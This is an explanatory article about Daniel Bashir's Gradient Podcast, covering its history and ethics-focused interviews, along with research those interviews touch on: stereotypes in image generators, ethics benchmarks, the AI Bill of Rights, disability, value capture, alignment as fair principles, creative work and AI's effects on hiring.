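# Daniel Bashir's Gradient Podcast on AI ethics, fairness and societal harms

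## The podcast, its host and its approach to ethics

The Gradient Podcast, listed in podcast directories as *The Gradient: Perspectives on AI*, is a series of interviews about artificial intelligence hosted by Daniel Bashir. Most episodes run for more than an hour. Most of the guests are researchers, but Bashir also talks to company founders, philosophers, historians and journalists. Only a minority of episodes focus on ethics, and whole episodes cover technical subjects such as circuit-board design and the theory of computation. Bashir has also interviewed people who measure stereotypes in image generators, calculate the carbon emissions of AI models, and consider whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

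The podcast began as an offshoot of *The Gradient*, a volunteer-run online magazine about AI. On November 21, 2024, Bashir told *The Gradient*'s subscribers that the project was about six years old, which puts its start around 2018. The team had added a newsletter and the podcast about four years earlier, so around 2020 or 2021. The team earned a little money through Substack, which hosts both, and spent it on software subscriptions and trying to pay its members "a bit."

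The show's description on Apple Podcasts credits Bashir with hosting, recording, researching and producing it. He probably wasn't the only interviewer early on. Andrey Kurenkov, another member of the Gradient team, seems to have done a good number of episodes. Rephonic's *the gradient podcast*, a listing on a podcast-statistics site, shows him answering a question in November 2024 about "the few dozen interviews you did," though this is thin evidence and doesn't date the interviews. Bashir was interviewing by 2022 at the latest, since he later linked to a conversation he had that year with Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy. Kurenkov also works on a separate podcast, *Last Week in AI*, and people confuse the two. When Kathleen Fisher of DARPA, the US military's research agency, mentioned "the Gradient podcast" in her December 2023 episode, Bashir added a note that she meant *Last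 Week in AI*.

From mid-October 2023 to mid-September 2024, Bashir released an interview almost every Thursday, 47 in 48 weeks, with a break only at Thanksgiving. The pace then slowed, and no interviews appeared for two months after October 10. The November announcement came during that gap. Bashir admitted that at least some of the team were "running on fumes." The magazine would stop taking pitches for unwritten articles, but the newsletter would continue. The podcast would continue "at a slower pace" and eventually leave The Gradient because its range had expanded.

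New episodes became very infrequent. Bashir published two more interviews in December 2024, then none until November 26, 2025, when he spoke with Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, about value alignment. This means making AI systems act in line with human values, which includes deciding whose values count. Episode 144, Bashir's fourth yearly roundup of AI news with the investor Nathan Benaich, followed on January 22, 2026. It was still the newest episode on May 11, 2026, and the show was still on The Gradient's Substack. The rest of the project had slowed too. In mid-2025, The Gradient's front page listed no newsletter issue later than September 2024, and nothing at all between a podcast episode of December 26, 2024 and an essay of June 4, 2025.

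The podcast's audience is small by public measures. In June 2024 Bashir celebrated reaching 40 ratings on Apple Podcasts. Around the end of 2025 his page on Castbox, a podcast directory, showed 214 subscribers and 5,909 plays, though those figures exclude people who listen elsewhere. The same page listed 148 items when the newest episode, Gabriel's, was number 143. Part of the mismatch arises because Bashir used the numbers 122, 129 and 136 twice each. A guest's name and a date therefore identify an episode more reliably than its number.

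### How Bashir interviews

Bashir usually reads a guest's work and then goes through it with them piece by piece. A typical episode, from December 7, 2023, features Vera Liao of Microsoft Research, who studies how people use and understand AI systems. They spend the first 26 minutes on Liao's background and general questions about explaining AI to its users. The rest of Bashir's published outline is largely a sequence of Liao's papers. *Questioning the AI*, on designing explanations for users, takes nearly 16 minutes, *Expanding Explainability* takes eight, and *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* takes almost ten. A paper on transparency in large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, takes up much of the last half hour. Bashir listed eight papers and several blog posts under "Papers mentioned/read" for his May 2024 episode with the philosopher David Thorstad.

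This makes for long interviews. Of the 54 from autumn 2023 to January 2026, 46 last more than an hour and 11 last more than two. The longest, with the philosopher Pete Wolfendale, runs for two hours and 53 minutes. Philosophers account for eight of the 54 interviews but four of the 11 longest.

Building interviews on a reading list helps when the subject is ethics, because a guest who has argued something in print can expect questions about the steps of the argument, where a shorter interview might stop at the conclusion. But the format probably suits people who write papers and books better than people who know about AI's harms from organizing workers or from having an automated decision go against them.

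Bashir also brings his own interests, some of which recur across episodes. Technological determinism, the belief that technology develops along a fixed path to which society can only adapt, appears in the outlines for Wolfendale, the technology critic L. M. Sacasas, the computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris and Gabriel. Another is "projectivism", a term from philosophy for, roughly, the idea that people read their own attitudes into the world and then mistake them for features of it. Between May 30 and August 22, 2024, Bashir listed it as a topic with a historian of the Chinese typewriter, a philosopher of games, Sacasas and a psychologist who studies drawing. Four such different guests are unlikely to have raised it independently, so Bashir was probably thinking about it that summer and kept asking about it.

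Bashir sometimes tries to challenge his guests. The outline for his December 2023 episode with the neuroscientist Peter Tse includes the entry "Daniel makes another attempt to push back," followed by a clown emoji.

All of this comes from the show notes that Bashir publishes with each episode, which include a summary, a timed outline and links to the works discussed. They are good evidence of who came on, when, for how long, and which subjects and papers came up, but poor evidence of what anyone thinks. For example, the January 2026 outline has an entry that reads "Cybersecurity as a bigger risk than existential risk." Benaich or Bashir may have argued that, or one of them may have raised it in order to reject it. The notes for the philosopher Seth Lazar's episode open with a sharp remark about people who mistake their experience of current technology for *a priori* reasoning, without quotation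 marks or attribution. The timings may also contain errors, since a few entries in the outline for the philosopher Kevin Dorst's episode are out of order. A guest's own writing is a better source for that guest's position, and only the recording or a transcript can establish what guest and host said to each other.

### How much of the show concerns ethics

Between seven and ten of the 54 interviews (roughly an eighth to a fifth) center on ethics, social harm or the risks of AI, depending on how three borderline cases are counted. Thorstad's episode has "the Case Against Longtermism" in its title, but the outline covers theories of rationality for the first hour and 37 minutes. (Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, often because so many people may live in it.) Wolfendale's notes list "the flaws in longtermist thinking" first among the topics, but the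 outline gives the subject about 19 of 173 minutes. Liao works in a Microsoft group on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics, but the conversation is mostly about designing explanations. The table includes all three.

| Date | Guest | Position at the time | Main subjects | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 7, 2023 | Vera Liao (borderline) | Microsoft Research | Explaining AI systems to the people who use them | 1h 37m |
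| Apr 18, 2024 | Sasha Luccioni | Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | Carbon emissions; stereotypes in image generators | 1h 03m |
| May 2, 2024 | David Thorstad (borderline) | Vanderbilt University | Limited rationality; objections to longtermism | 2h 19m |
| May 23, 2024 | Seth Lazar | Australian National University | Political philosophy of AI; near-term and long-term risks | 1h 50m |
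| Jun 13, 2024 | C. Thi Nguyen | University of Utah | How people lose control of their values; measurement and gamification | 1h 30m |
| Aug 8, 2024 | Pete Wolfendale (borderline) | Independent philosopher | Reason, selfhood, objections to longtermism | 2h 53m |
| Aug 15, 2024 | L. M. Sacasas | Christian Study Center of Gainesville | Handing human skills over to technology; the good life | 1h 47m |
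| Sep 5, 2024 | Davidad Dalrymple | ARIA, a British government research agency | AI risk; mathematical guarantees of safety | 1h 21m |
| Sep 12, 2024 | Meredith Ringel Morris | Google DeepMind | Disability and AI; AI replicas of people, living or dead | 1h 38m |
| Nov 26, 2025 | Iason Gabriel | Google DeepMind | Value alignment; AI's effects on social life | 59m |

Eight of these ten interviews were published between mid-April and mid-September 2024. Bashir published 22 interviews in those five months, so more than a third dealt substantially with ethics, compared with two of the other 32. That fits the reason he gave in November for eventually taking the podcast elsewhere. By then it had moved some distance from the "technical interviews" described in its tagline.

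Half of the ten guests are philosophers. Liao and Morris come from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. Four guests worked for companies that build or distribute AI, two of them for Google DeepMind. Bashir introduces none of the guests as a lawyer, a union organizer or a representative of people harmed by an AI system. The count excludes the 93 numbered episodes before autumn 2023, so a critic missing from the table may still have appeared on the show.

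Ethics also comes up briefly in interviews about other subjects, so the ten episodes in the table don't include all of the podcast's coverage. The video journalist Joss Fong's March 2024 episode has six and a half minutes under the heading "Obvious bias in generative AI." Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound or video from a prompt. Divyansh Kaushik, who worked on AI policy in Washington, came on in autumn 2023 mainly to discuss immigration, China and regulation, but the outline includes seven minutes on existential risk. Two officials from the New South Wales education department spent part of their July 2024 episode on value alignment and equity in a chatbot for schools. These segments include a fair amount about what AI does to people, often from those building the systems.

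### The sociotechnical critique

Several of these guests start from the sociotechnical critique, the view that an AI system's effects come from the model together with the institutions, incentives and people around it, so a purely technical fix is often not enough. Suppose a hospital installs a model that flags patients for extra care. The model may do well on test data and still fail on the ward because it raises so many alarms that nurses start ignoring them, or because managers use its scores to justify cutting staff. Making the model slightly more accurate would not help with either problem.

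Liao's outline lists "the sociotechnical gap" early, and one of the linked papers, *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap*, applies the idea to how researchers test models. In Lazar's episode, Bashir set aside about five minutes for "Sociotechnical lenses, narrowly technical solutions." Luccioni's episode begins with how she became interested in sociotechnical work.

A weakness of the critique is that if everything around a system matters, it can be hard to tell what anyone should change first. Some failures are also technical. A speech recognizer that makes errors on an accent because its training data contained too little of it may just need more recordings. The definition relies heavily on the word "often", and whether it applies depends on the case.

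### Present harms and existential risk

People who worry about AI also disagree about which worry should come first. Present harms, often called near-term harms, are damage that AI systems already do, such as discrimination, exploitation or pollution. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. People can care about both, so the dispute is mostly over priority. Researchers' time, donors' money and legislators' patience are limited, and people on each side suspect the other of using them up.

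Much depends on whether work on current harms and work on future ones really compete. Sometimes they must, because a grant that pays for an audit of hiring software can't also pay for research on controlling a system more capable than its makers. Other measures could serve both, such as a law that let outside inspectors examine AI companies' models for discrimination and dangerous capabilities. Bashir put this question to Lazar in May 2024, or at least planned to. The outline allots seven minutes to whether the two kinds of work draw resources from each other, and the summary lists as a topic why managing the two "isn't always zero-sum."

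The guest list doesn't show which side Bashir favors. Luccioni, who discussed emissions and stereotypes, and Dalrymple, who discussed what might go wrong once machines match or exceed human abilities, appeared within five months of each other. Nguyen appeared between them. In the outline of Nguyen's episode, Bashir added a disclaimer beside an entry on "AGI millenarianism," the expectation that such machines will bring a new age, saying that he doesn't know what is going to happen with the world, either.

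## Bias, fairness and what can be measured

In AI research, "fairness" can mean that a system makes mistakes about equally often for different groups of people, that it depicts those groups about equally often, or that it gives proper weight to the interests of everyone it affects. Researchers can measure the first two fairly easily. Five of Bashir's guests have worked on what such measurements capture, and most of them have doubts about how much researchers can learn from them.

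### Stereotypes in image generators

Sasha Luccioni leads work on AI and climate at Hugging Face, and Bashir spent more than half of their April 2024 interview on AI's energy use. He spent another 13 minutes on a study of representational bias, a system's tendency to show some social groups rarely or only in stereotyped roles.

In *Stable Bias* (2023), Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues tested three of the best image generators available at the start of that year: Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and OpenAI's DALL·E 2. They asked each for a "photo portrait" of a person in each of 146 occupations taken from a US Bureau of Labor Statistics list. They made 210 pictures per system for "laboratory technician" alone.

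The team declined to count the women and the Black people in the pictures, because an invented person has no gender or ethnicity and any label would be a guess from appearance. Instead, they made a second set of pictures to compare with the first. The prompts for this set left out the occupation and asked for a person "at work", combining one of four gender phrases ("man", "woman", "non-binary person" or just "person") with one of 17 ethnicity phrases. The 68 combinations produced 2,040 pictures.

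A vision model then converted each of these pictures into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar-looking portraits, and a clustering algorithm sorted them into 24 groups. Pictures from prompts for women and for non-binary people often landed in the same cluster, so a cluster doesn't correspond to one identity. But the researchers knew which prompts had produced the pictures in each cluster, so when they assigned the occupation pictures to the same clusters, they could see whom those pictures resembled.

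The occupation pictures mostly resembled White men. One cluster, made up largely of pictures from prompts for White men or for people of unstated gender, contained 40.1% of them. The four main clusters in which "woman" was a leading phrase together contained 25.5%. The team ranked the occupations by their share of women workers and divided them into fifths, then did the same for Black workers, to test whether the generators reproduced the US workforce's imbalances or exaggerated them.

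| Occupations | Share of US workers | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth with the fewest women | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Fifth with the most women | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |
| Fifth with the fewest Black workers | 4.7% | 6.6% | 4.8% | 3.9% |
| Middle fifth | 10.5% | 7.3% | 8.1% | 3.4% |
| Fifth with the most Black workers | 22.1% | 16.8% | 16.1% | 4.5% |

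The last three columns give the share of pictures in clusters where "woman" or "Black" was a leading phrase. DALL·E 2 did worst. In occupations where women hold nearly half the jobs, only 6% of its pictures fell in the "woman" clusters. Its figures for Black workers barely change from the first group of occupations to the last, even though the real share of Black workers rises almost fivefold.

The comparison with the workforce is loose because these shares are not head counts. One of the clusters the paper's rule counted as "Black" also drew on prompts for Southeast Asian and Indigenous people, which probably makes the generators look somewhat more diverse than they were. A cruder test, in which a separate AI model captioned the pictures, gave the same ranking. Nearly all the captions mentioned a gender. Women made up 38% of those mentions for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 33% for Stable Diffusion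 2 and 20% for DALL·E 2, against 47% of workers in these occupations. For singers and cleaners, however, the captions overrepresented women.

It is unclear why DALL·E 2 did so badly. In July 2022, before the study, OpenAI had announced a technique for making DALL·E 2's pictures of people more diverse. It had also found that filtering explicit images out of the training data made bias worse. Luccioni and colleagues could only send prompts to DALL·E 2, so they couldn't tell whether OpenAI was rewriting those prompts or changing the model from one day to the next.

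The workforce is also only one possible baseline. An image generator that matched it perfectly would show women in about 87% of its pictures of the most female-dominated jobs. That might suit someone illustrating a report on working conditions in nursing, but a teacher choosing pictures for a careers lesson might want to avoid it. Researchers can use the data to measure how far a system departs from a baseline, but someone has to choose which baseline to use.

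All three generators are now old. *BiasIG*, an April 2026 benchmark, covers eight open models. Seven show men and women in fairly balanced numbers, and the exception is Stable Diffusion 1.5, a close relative of a model Luccioni tested. Racial diversity is still poor in those seven, and the models produce stereotyped images when a scene contains several people. So gender balance seems to have improved much more than racial balance. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for the newest commercial generators.

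### The trouble with an ethics score

Bashir's outline then gives six minutes to why Luccioni and the philosopher Travis LaCroix think nobody can build a benchmark for whether an AI system is ethical. Their argument seems at first to conflict with *Stable Bias*. The published version, *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2025), defines a benchmark as a dataset plus a metric for scoring a model on it. Scoring requires right answers, and while a researcher can check whether a photograph shows a cat, it is much less clear what to check a moral verdict against.

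LaCroix and Luccioni's main example is the Moral Machine, an online game in which people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, such as passengers or pedestrians, the young or the old. They argue that if a developer scored a car's software by how often it agreed with the players, the score would measure agreement with the average opinion of whoever played. People's stated preferences don't establish what a car ought to do. Moral dilemmas also have no agreed answers, because philosophers design them to expose conflicts between theories.

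The deeper objection is that a benchmark for ethics assumes moral realism, the view that moral facts exist independently of anyone's opinions. LaCroix and Luccioni don't deny realism, but they point out that philosophers dispute it, so engineers can't simply assume it. They add that even if realism is true, endless rare situations arise that no dataset contains, and a model that scored well could still act terribly in one of them.

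They propose asking about values instead, since this forces researchers to state which values they mean and whose. On that reading, *Stable Bias* is consistent with the argument, because it measures departure from a stated baseline and doesn't certify any generator as fair.

The argument against calling a model "ethical" because of a test score is convincing, but it doesn't show that testing is "impossible". Rare situations are a problem for tests of medical software too, and people usually conclude only that the score is incomplete. A test limited to cases where almost everyone agrees, such as refusing to help plan a kidnapping, could also be useful whether or not moral facts exist. LaCroix and Luccioni also describe values as "unambiguously relative", which a moral realist would dispute.

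Their paper also argues that AI benchmarks reward accuracy and ignore the resources used to achieve it. A model that gains half a percentage point after a month of computing still counts as better than one that gains slightly less in a week. Luccioni has tried to supply some of the missing data with *Power Hungry Processing* (Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell, 2023), which measured the electricity that 88 models used to answer 1,000 queries. Sorting text into categories took 0.002 kilowatt-hours on average, generating text 0.047 and generating images 2.9. The least efficient image generator used about half a smartphone charge per picture.

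Those averages depend heavily on the set-up, since the text generators produced only ten new tokens (words or pieces of words) per query. Full chatbot answers are longer. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) estimates that a typical ChatGPT query uses about 0.3 watt-hours, roughly six times the earlier average for text but only a tenth of a commonly quoted figure.

### A bill of rights without legal force

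Someone still has to decide which harms to test for. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, helped the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy write the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. The office published it in October 2022, and he appeared on the podcast three months later.

The Blueprint has five principles. Automated systems should be safe and effective, and should not discriminate. People should have protection against abusive uses of their data, and some say in how others use it. They should know when an automated system is in use and how it contributed to a decision about them. They should be able to opt out where appropriate and reach a human who can correct mistakes. The second principle, on discrimination, is the closest to Luccioni's work. Under it, developers should test for disparities between groups before and after release, and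 the public should be able to read independent evaluations.

The Blueprint stated that it was non-binding and was not US government policy. A job applicant whom a hiring system had unfairly rejected could sue under existing discrimination law, but not under the Blueprint.

The Blueprint had some influence for a while. President Biden cited it in an executive order on AI in October 2023, and in March 2024 the White House budget office told federal agencies to assess AI systems that affect people's rights. President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. The Blueprint had never been law, so it didn't need to be repealed, but it disappeared from the White House website with the change of administration. The National Archives keeps a copy. In April 2025 the budget office replaced the agency rules but still required testing and human oversight for "high-impact" uses. A few of the practices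 therefore outlasted the Blueprint, mainly where officials had turned them into instructions.

Venkatasubramanian had earlier written about why such tests mislead. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), which he wrote with Andrew Selbst and three colleagues, describes a "portability trap". Programmers like tools that work anywhere, so they are tempted to reuse a definition of fairness that suits one setting, such as lending, in another, such as criminal sentencing, where a mistake means something quite different.

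### People who don't fit the groups

Tests for disparities also need groups to compare, and disability is hard to define as a group. Bashir's summary of his September 2024 interview with Meredith Ringel Morris, which the podcast directory Metacast reproduces in *Meredith Ringel Morris* (2024), lists "Disability studies and AI" among four topics. Morris co-wrote the report *Disability, Bias, and AI* (2019) with Meredith Whittaker and others for the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social effects. They argue that disability covers such different bodies, minds and circumstances that researchers can't treat it as one more column in a dataset. Its boundaries shift, people move in and out of it, and many have good reasons not to disclose it.

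An average error rate for a group can hide failures for some of its members. Suppose a company tests its speech recognizer on 1,000 disabled people. For 950 of them, whose speech is typical, it gets 5% of words wrong, the same as for non-disabled people. For the other 50, who have a condition that slurs their speech, it gets 60% wrong. The error rate for the whole disabled group is 7.75%, less than three points higher than for non-disabled people. That gap might well pass an audit, although the product is useless to one in 20 of the disabled people tested.

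The company should test people with slurred speech separately. But slurred speech also varies with its cause and severity, and even with how tired the speaker is. Dividing the group further leaves fewer people in each test, until the results are mostly noise.

More data won't always help either. Jutta Treviranus, who studies inclusive design, has described testing a simulation for training self-driving cars with the example of a friend who pushes her wheelchair backward with her feet. The simulated car drove through the intersection and hit her. After the software was trained on more pictures of people in wheelchairs, it did the same with greater confidence, presumably because most wheelchairs in the new pictures were moving forward.

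Image generators have a version of the problem. *Stable Bias* varied gender and ethnicity in its prompts but not disability, and a method based on how portraits look would miss the many disabilities that don't show. For *"They Only Care to Show Us the Wheelchair"* (2024), Kelly Avery Mack and colleagues showed generated pictures to 25 disabled people in focus groups. The participants kept finding the same reductive images, with wheelchairs representing disability in general. The focus groups revealed a fault that nobody had written a metric for, though such groups can't rank eight models against each other.

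### What a score leaves behind

The work of the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen helps explain why institutions keep choosing rankings over focus groups. Metacast's description of his June 2024 interview says it covered "the tradeoffs of legibility, aggregation, and simplification," and Bashir linked to a paper published the month before. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) draws on the historian Theodore Porter, who contrasts two old measures of land. A hide was the amount of land needed to support a family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, whereas an acre is the same size everywhere. The hide carried more useful information, but only locals could judge it, while a distant official could add up acres without knowing anything about the soil.

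Nguyen argues that people in different settings can use a metric because it leaves out context. A written comment on a student's essay makes sense to people who know the student and the course, while an admissions officer who knows neither can still understand a grade. Large institutions need information that strangers can compare and add up, so they can't recover the lost context just by choosing a better metric.

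Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for cases where someone with rich or still-forming values meets a simplified version of them, often a number from an institution, and adopts that version unchanged in place of their own. When *US News & World Report* began ranking American law schools, many applicants stopped asking what they wanted from a legal education and aimed for the highest-ranked school that would take them. Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) reported that Nguyen restated the idea on a podcast to promote a book, *The Score*.

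Suppose a fairness score for image generators runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a system spreads its pictures of people more evenly across ethnic groups. Much as acres let people compare plots of land they haven't seen, the score would let executives compare this year's model with last year's, and let a regulator compare companies, without looking at any pictures, but it would leave out what the pictures were for.

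In February 2024, Google's Gemini generated images of people of color as Nazi-era German soldiers, and Google temporarily stopped it from generating images of people. The company explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range made no sense. Those images would have raised Gemini's result on the imagined score.

Using a score isn't in itself value capture. Nguyen allows for proxies that people keep under review and drop when they stop serving the original purpose. The danger is subtle because a company's staff may still sincerely say they care about fairness while settling every decision by whether the score went up.

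In a slightly fictionalized example in the paper, humanities faculty at Nguyen's university agree to push for 5% more posts and a 20% increase in the representation of people of color. Nguyen also wanted creative work and a diversity of intellectual interests, but the group had no way to track those over several years. The faculty chose the targets themselves, but the need to act together still led them to leave out whatever they couldn't count.

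There are good arguments for measurement, and Nguyen makes many of them. Institutions act on what they measure, so they can easily ignore a harm that nobody counts. Before *Stable Bias*, people could dismiss a complaint that DALL·E 2 drew too few women as the result of a few unlucky prompts. The paper's table of percentages made that much harder. Nguyen accepts that shared, simple targets are worth their drawbacks for some large problems, such as climate change and vaccination, and suggests setting some values nationally, others locally and others individually.

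Stereotyping by a system with millions of users looks like a larger-scale problem, which is a reason to count instances of it. But researchers would still need the people in Mack's focus groups to notice what the count has missed and to say when it is no longer useful.

### Alignment as the fair treatment of claims

Iason Gabriel starts from the disagreement about values that LaCroix and Luccioni end with. According to the notes for the November 2025 interview, Bashir spent nearly six minutes on the American political philosopher John Rawls and another five on "overlapping consensus", Rawls's term for agreement on political principles among people with different religious and moral views. Bashir also linked to *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), in which Gabriel and Geoff Keeling apply this kind of thinking to AI.

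Gabriel and Keeling begin with two popular answers to what an AI system should be aligned with. One is its user's intentions. The other is a short list of qualities, usually helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They think both are incomplete. For example, a landlord may ask an assistant to write a letter that frightens a tenant into leaving. The landlord's intention is clear, but the letter also affects the tenant. Being helpful to the landlord conflicts with being harmless to the tenant, and the list provides no way to decide whose interest should come first.

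They also think both answers are justified in the wrong way. People affected by a powerful system are owed reasons they could accept, and the tenant could not accept "the user wanted it" as a reason. A developer also can't just pick the correct moral theory and build it in, because people in a free society disagree about morality and will continue to. But they might agree on a fair way to settle the matter. Gabriel and Keeling therefore want to align AI with principles produced by fair processes, and they expect those principles to differ between, say, medicine and education. On this view, a system that does exactly what its user asked could still be misaligned if it gives too little weight to someone else's claim.

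This avoids the main problem with an ethics benchmark because it doesn't depend on agreed moral answers. But people also disagree about which procedures are fair. Someone must decide who takes part, whether a majority can outvote a small group with a lot at stake, and what happens when the process produces a principle the company dislikes.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot. That gave the public more say than it usually gets, but the organizers chose the participants and the method, and people outside the United States had no part in it. Even a representative sample of that size would include few people for whom speech recognition fails. Gabriel and Keeling can reasonably answer that such a process was not fair enough. They would then need to explain which inequalities between participants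 matter and how much, and people who disagree about fairness will disagree about that too.

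## Creative work, jobs and the use of people's data

An illustrator whose drawings were used to train an image generator has a claim on the company that built it, even if she never uses the product. Suppose a magazine that used to hire her now generates covers in something close to her style. She could complain that a skill she spent years learning has lost its value, that she has lost the work, or that the company took her drawings without asking. People often make these complaints together, but they need different remedies. The magazine could still have dropped her even if the company had paid her for every drawing. A company could also copy her drawings without permission to build something that never competes with her, such as a tool that describes pictures to blind people.

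### Skill and creative capacity

Suhail Doshi, founder of the image-generation company Playground AI, came on the podcast in May 2024. Bashir's show notes list a segment of nearly five minutes on "Skill vs. creative capacity in art." Someone who can imagine a good melody but can't play an instrument has the capacity without the skill. An optimist could argue that generative AI supplies the missing skill, so more people get to make art and trained artists lose only their exclusivity. The notes don't show whether Doshi argued this, though the argument would suit a company that sells such a tool. His interview on another podcast, The Cognitive Revolution's *The Pixel Revolution with Playground AI's Suhail Doshi*, opens with the question of what happens to artists when anyone can create art.

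Skill and capacity may not be entirely separate. An illustrator often works out what a picture should be by drawing a few bad versions first. If an image generator lets her skip those drafts, she may also miss the better idea she would have had while drawing them.

AI can also supply the ideas and leave the execution to people. Anil Doshi, a management researcher with the same surname as the founder, and Oliver Hauser tested this in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024). They asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, some could request one story idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five. Readers then rated the stories without knowing which had involved AI. Writers who had scored low on a creativity test improved most with AI ideas, while the most creative writers gained little. The stories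 written with AI ideas also resembled one another more. The stories were very short and GPT-4 is now an old model, but the experiment gives some reason to doubt that machines will take over the craft and leave imagination to people.

The video journalist Joss Fong discussed similar subjects seven weeks before Suhail Doshi did. Bashir's outline for her episode has five minutes on AI video generation and the "limits of creativity," then another five on "Skill and creativity." The episode notes link to a short film on AI and creativity that Fong made for a festival run by Runway, a company that sells video generators.

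Another entry in Fong's outline pairs "iterative development" with "outsourcing quality control to the public." AI companies often release a product early and fix it as users report problems. A journalist who worked this way would publish first and check facts when viewers complained. The companies' best defense, that nobody can foresee everything millions of people will ask for, is reasonable for rare failures. It is less reasonable for the "obvious bias" that Fong's outline also lists, since *Stable Bias* found plenty of it by asking for portraits of people at work.

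Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied freelancers on the website Upwork in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2023). After ChatGPT came out, freelancers in writing-related occupations got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less than freelancers in less affected fields. Freelancers with strong track records did no better than the rest, and possibly worse. The data cover only a few months on one website, but they suggest that being good at the work didn't protect people. One possible reason is that clients who want adequate copy may not pay extra for excellent copy when adequate copy is nearly free.

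### AI in the newsroom

Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of *The Atlantic*, predicted in December 2022 that 2023 would be "the year AI actually changes the media business." For Thompson's February 2024 episode of the podcast, Bashir listed a segment of nearly four minutes on how journalists should use AI, with CNET and *Sports Illustrated* as examples of things going wrong.

In January 2023 the news site Futurism reported that CNET had been publishing personal-finance explainers written by AI under the byline "CNET Money Staff." One told readers that $10,000 in an account paying 3% interest would earn them $10,300 in a year, when it would earn $300. CNET reviewed 77 of these articles and corrected 41. That November, Futurism reported that *Sports Illustrated*'s website carried product reviews credited to people who didn't exist, with AI-generated portraits. The publisher blamed a contractor,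 AdVon Commerce, which said humans had written the reviews under pen names.

*Sports Illustrated* could have avoided its scandal by being honest about who wrote the reviews. CNET's problem was harder to solve. Human editors did review its articles, but arithmetic mistakes are easy to miss in fluent text, and checking every number carefully uses up much of the time the AI saved. AI is therefore better suited to tasks where a writer can judge the result at a glance, such as suggesting headlines or finding the dull paragraph in a draft. The outline has a separate entry on how AI can help writers, but it doesn't say which uses Thompson recommended.

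### Whether AI takes jobs

Bashir titled his February 2023 interview with Steve Miller, an emeritus professor of information systems, "Will AI Take Your Job? It's Not So Simple." Singapore Management University, where Miller taught, lists the trade-offs between automation and augmentation among the interview's topics. Automation means a machine does the work instead of a person, and augmentation means it helps the person do it. According to the outline, about 20 minutes of the interview cover the difficulty of getting AI to work inside organizations.

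In *Working with AI* (2022), a book of 29 case studies, Miller and Thomas Davenport had argued that AI mostly takes over tasks and rarely whole jobs, which leaves people free for harder work. At one life insurer, for example, software assesses applications so that underwriters can concentrate on the complicated ones.

This evidence is limited because the book describes only people who have jobs. Suppose the insurer used to hire ten trainees a year and start them on the simple applications, but now hires four. Every underwriter in the case study may be happier and more productive, but the book wouldn't include the six people who weren't hired.

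Three studies from 2026 suggest that researchers should look at that group. In the United States, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers (*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, August 2026). The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but saw no discernible fall in total headcount (*Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, October 2026). Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics (*StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

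The French result is consistent, though it may look contradictory. A firm of 100 people might lose ten a year and replace them with ten graduates. If it instead hires five graduates and five experienced workers, it still employs 100 people and has fired nobody, but it has halved its hiring of graduates.

The Canadian result calls for caution, because a weak economy can also make employers stop hiring beginners. The American comparison partly addresses this, since a general slump should hurt young people whether or not their jobs are exposed to AI. But it can't rule out a slump that hit exposed fields, such as software, for reasons other than AI. AI has probably made it harder for young Americans to start in some occupations, but whether it has done the same in Canada is unclear. Miller and Davenport's claim that AI is not mainly a job destroyer holds up fairly well for people who already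 have jobs, but less well for people trying to get hired.

Their emphasis on slow adoption looks less accurate now. In January 2026 Bashir cited figures from the payments company Ramp that put the share of US businesses paying for AI at 44%, up from 5% in early 2023, around when Miller's episode came out. But paying for a subscription is easier than reorganizing a department, so the effects on jobs could still come much later.

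Young workers had come up on the show before. In January 2024 Bashir interviewed Benjamin Breen, a historian of science and drugs, and listed a three-minute segment called "Automation, meta-skills, jobs — advice for early career." A meta-skill is, roughly, an ability that stays useful when the tools change, such as learning quickly or checking whether something is true. Breen has tried to teach that kind of checking. *Simulating History with ChatGPT* (2023) describes how he had students play through historical scenes with a chatbot and then research what it got wrong. That sounds like good preparation for working with AI, but it is advice for individuals. If a firm has four openings where it used to have ten, better preparation will only make applicants compete harder for the jobs that remain.

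*The Ethics of AI Business Practices* (2022), by AI governance researcher Blair Attard-Frost and two colleagues, reviewed 47 sets of AI ethics guidelines and found that they focus much more on how systems make decisions than on the business decisions behind them. One such business decision is how many job openings to offer. An insurer could pass a fairness audit of its underwriting software while cutting its trainee program, because the audit doesn't cover staffing.

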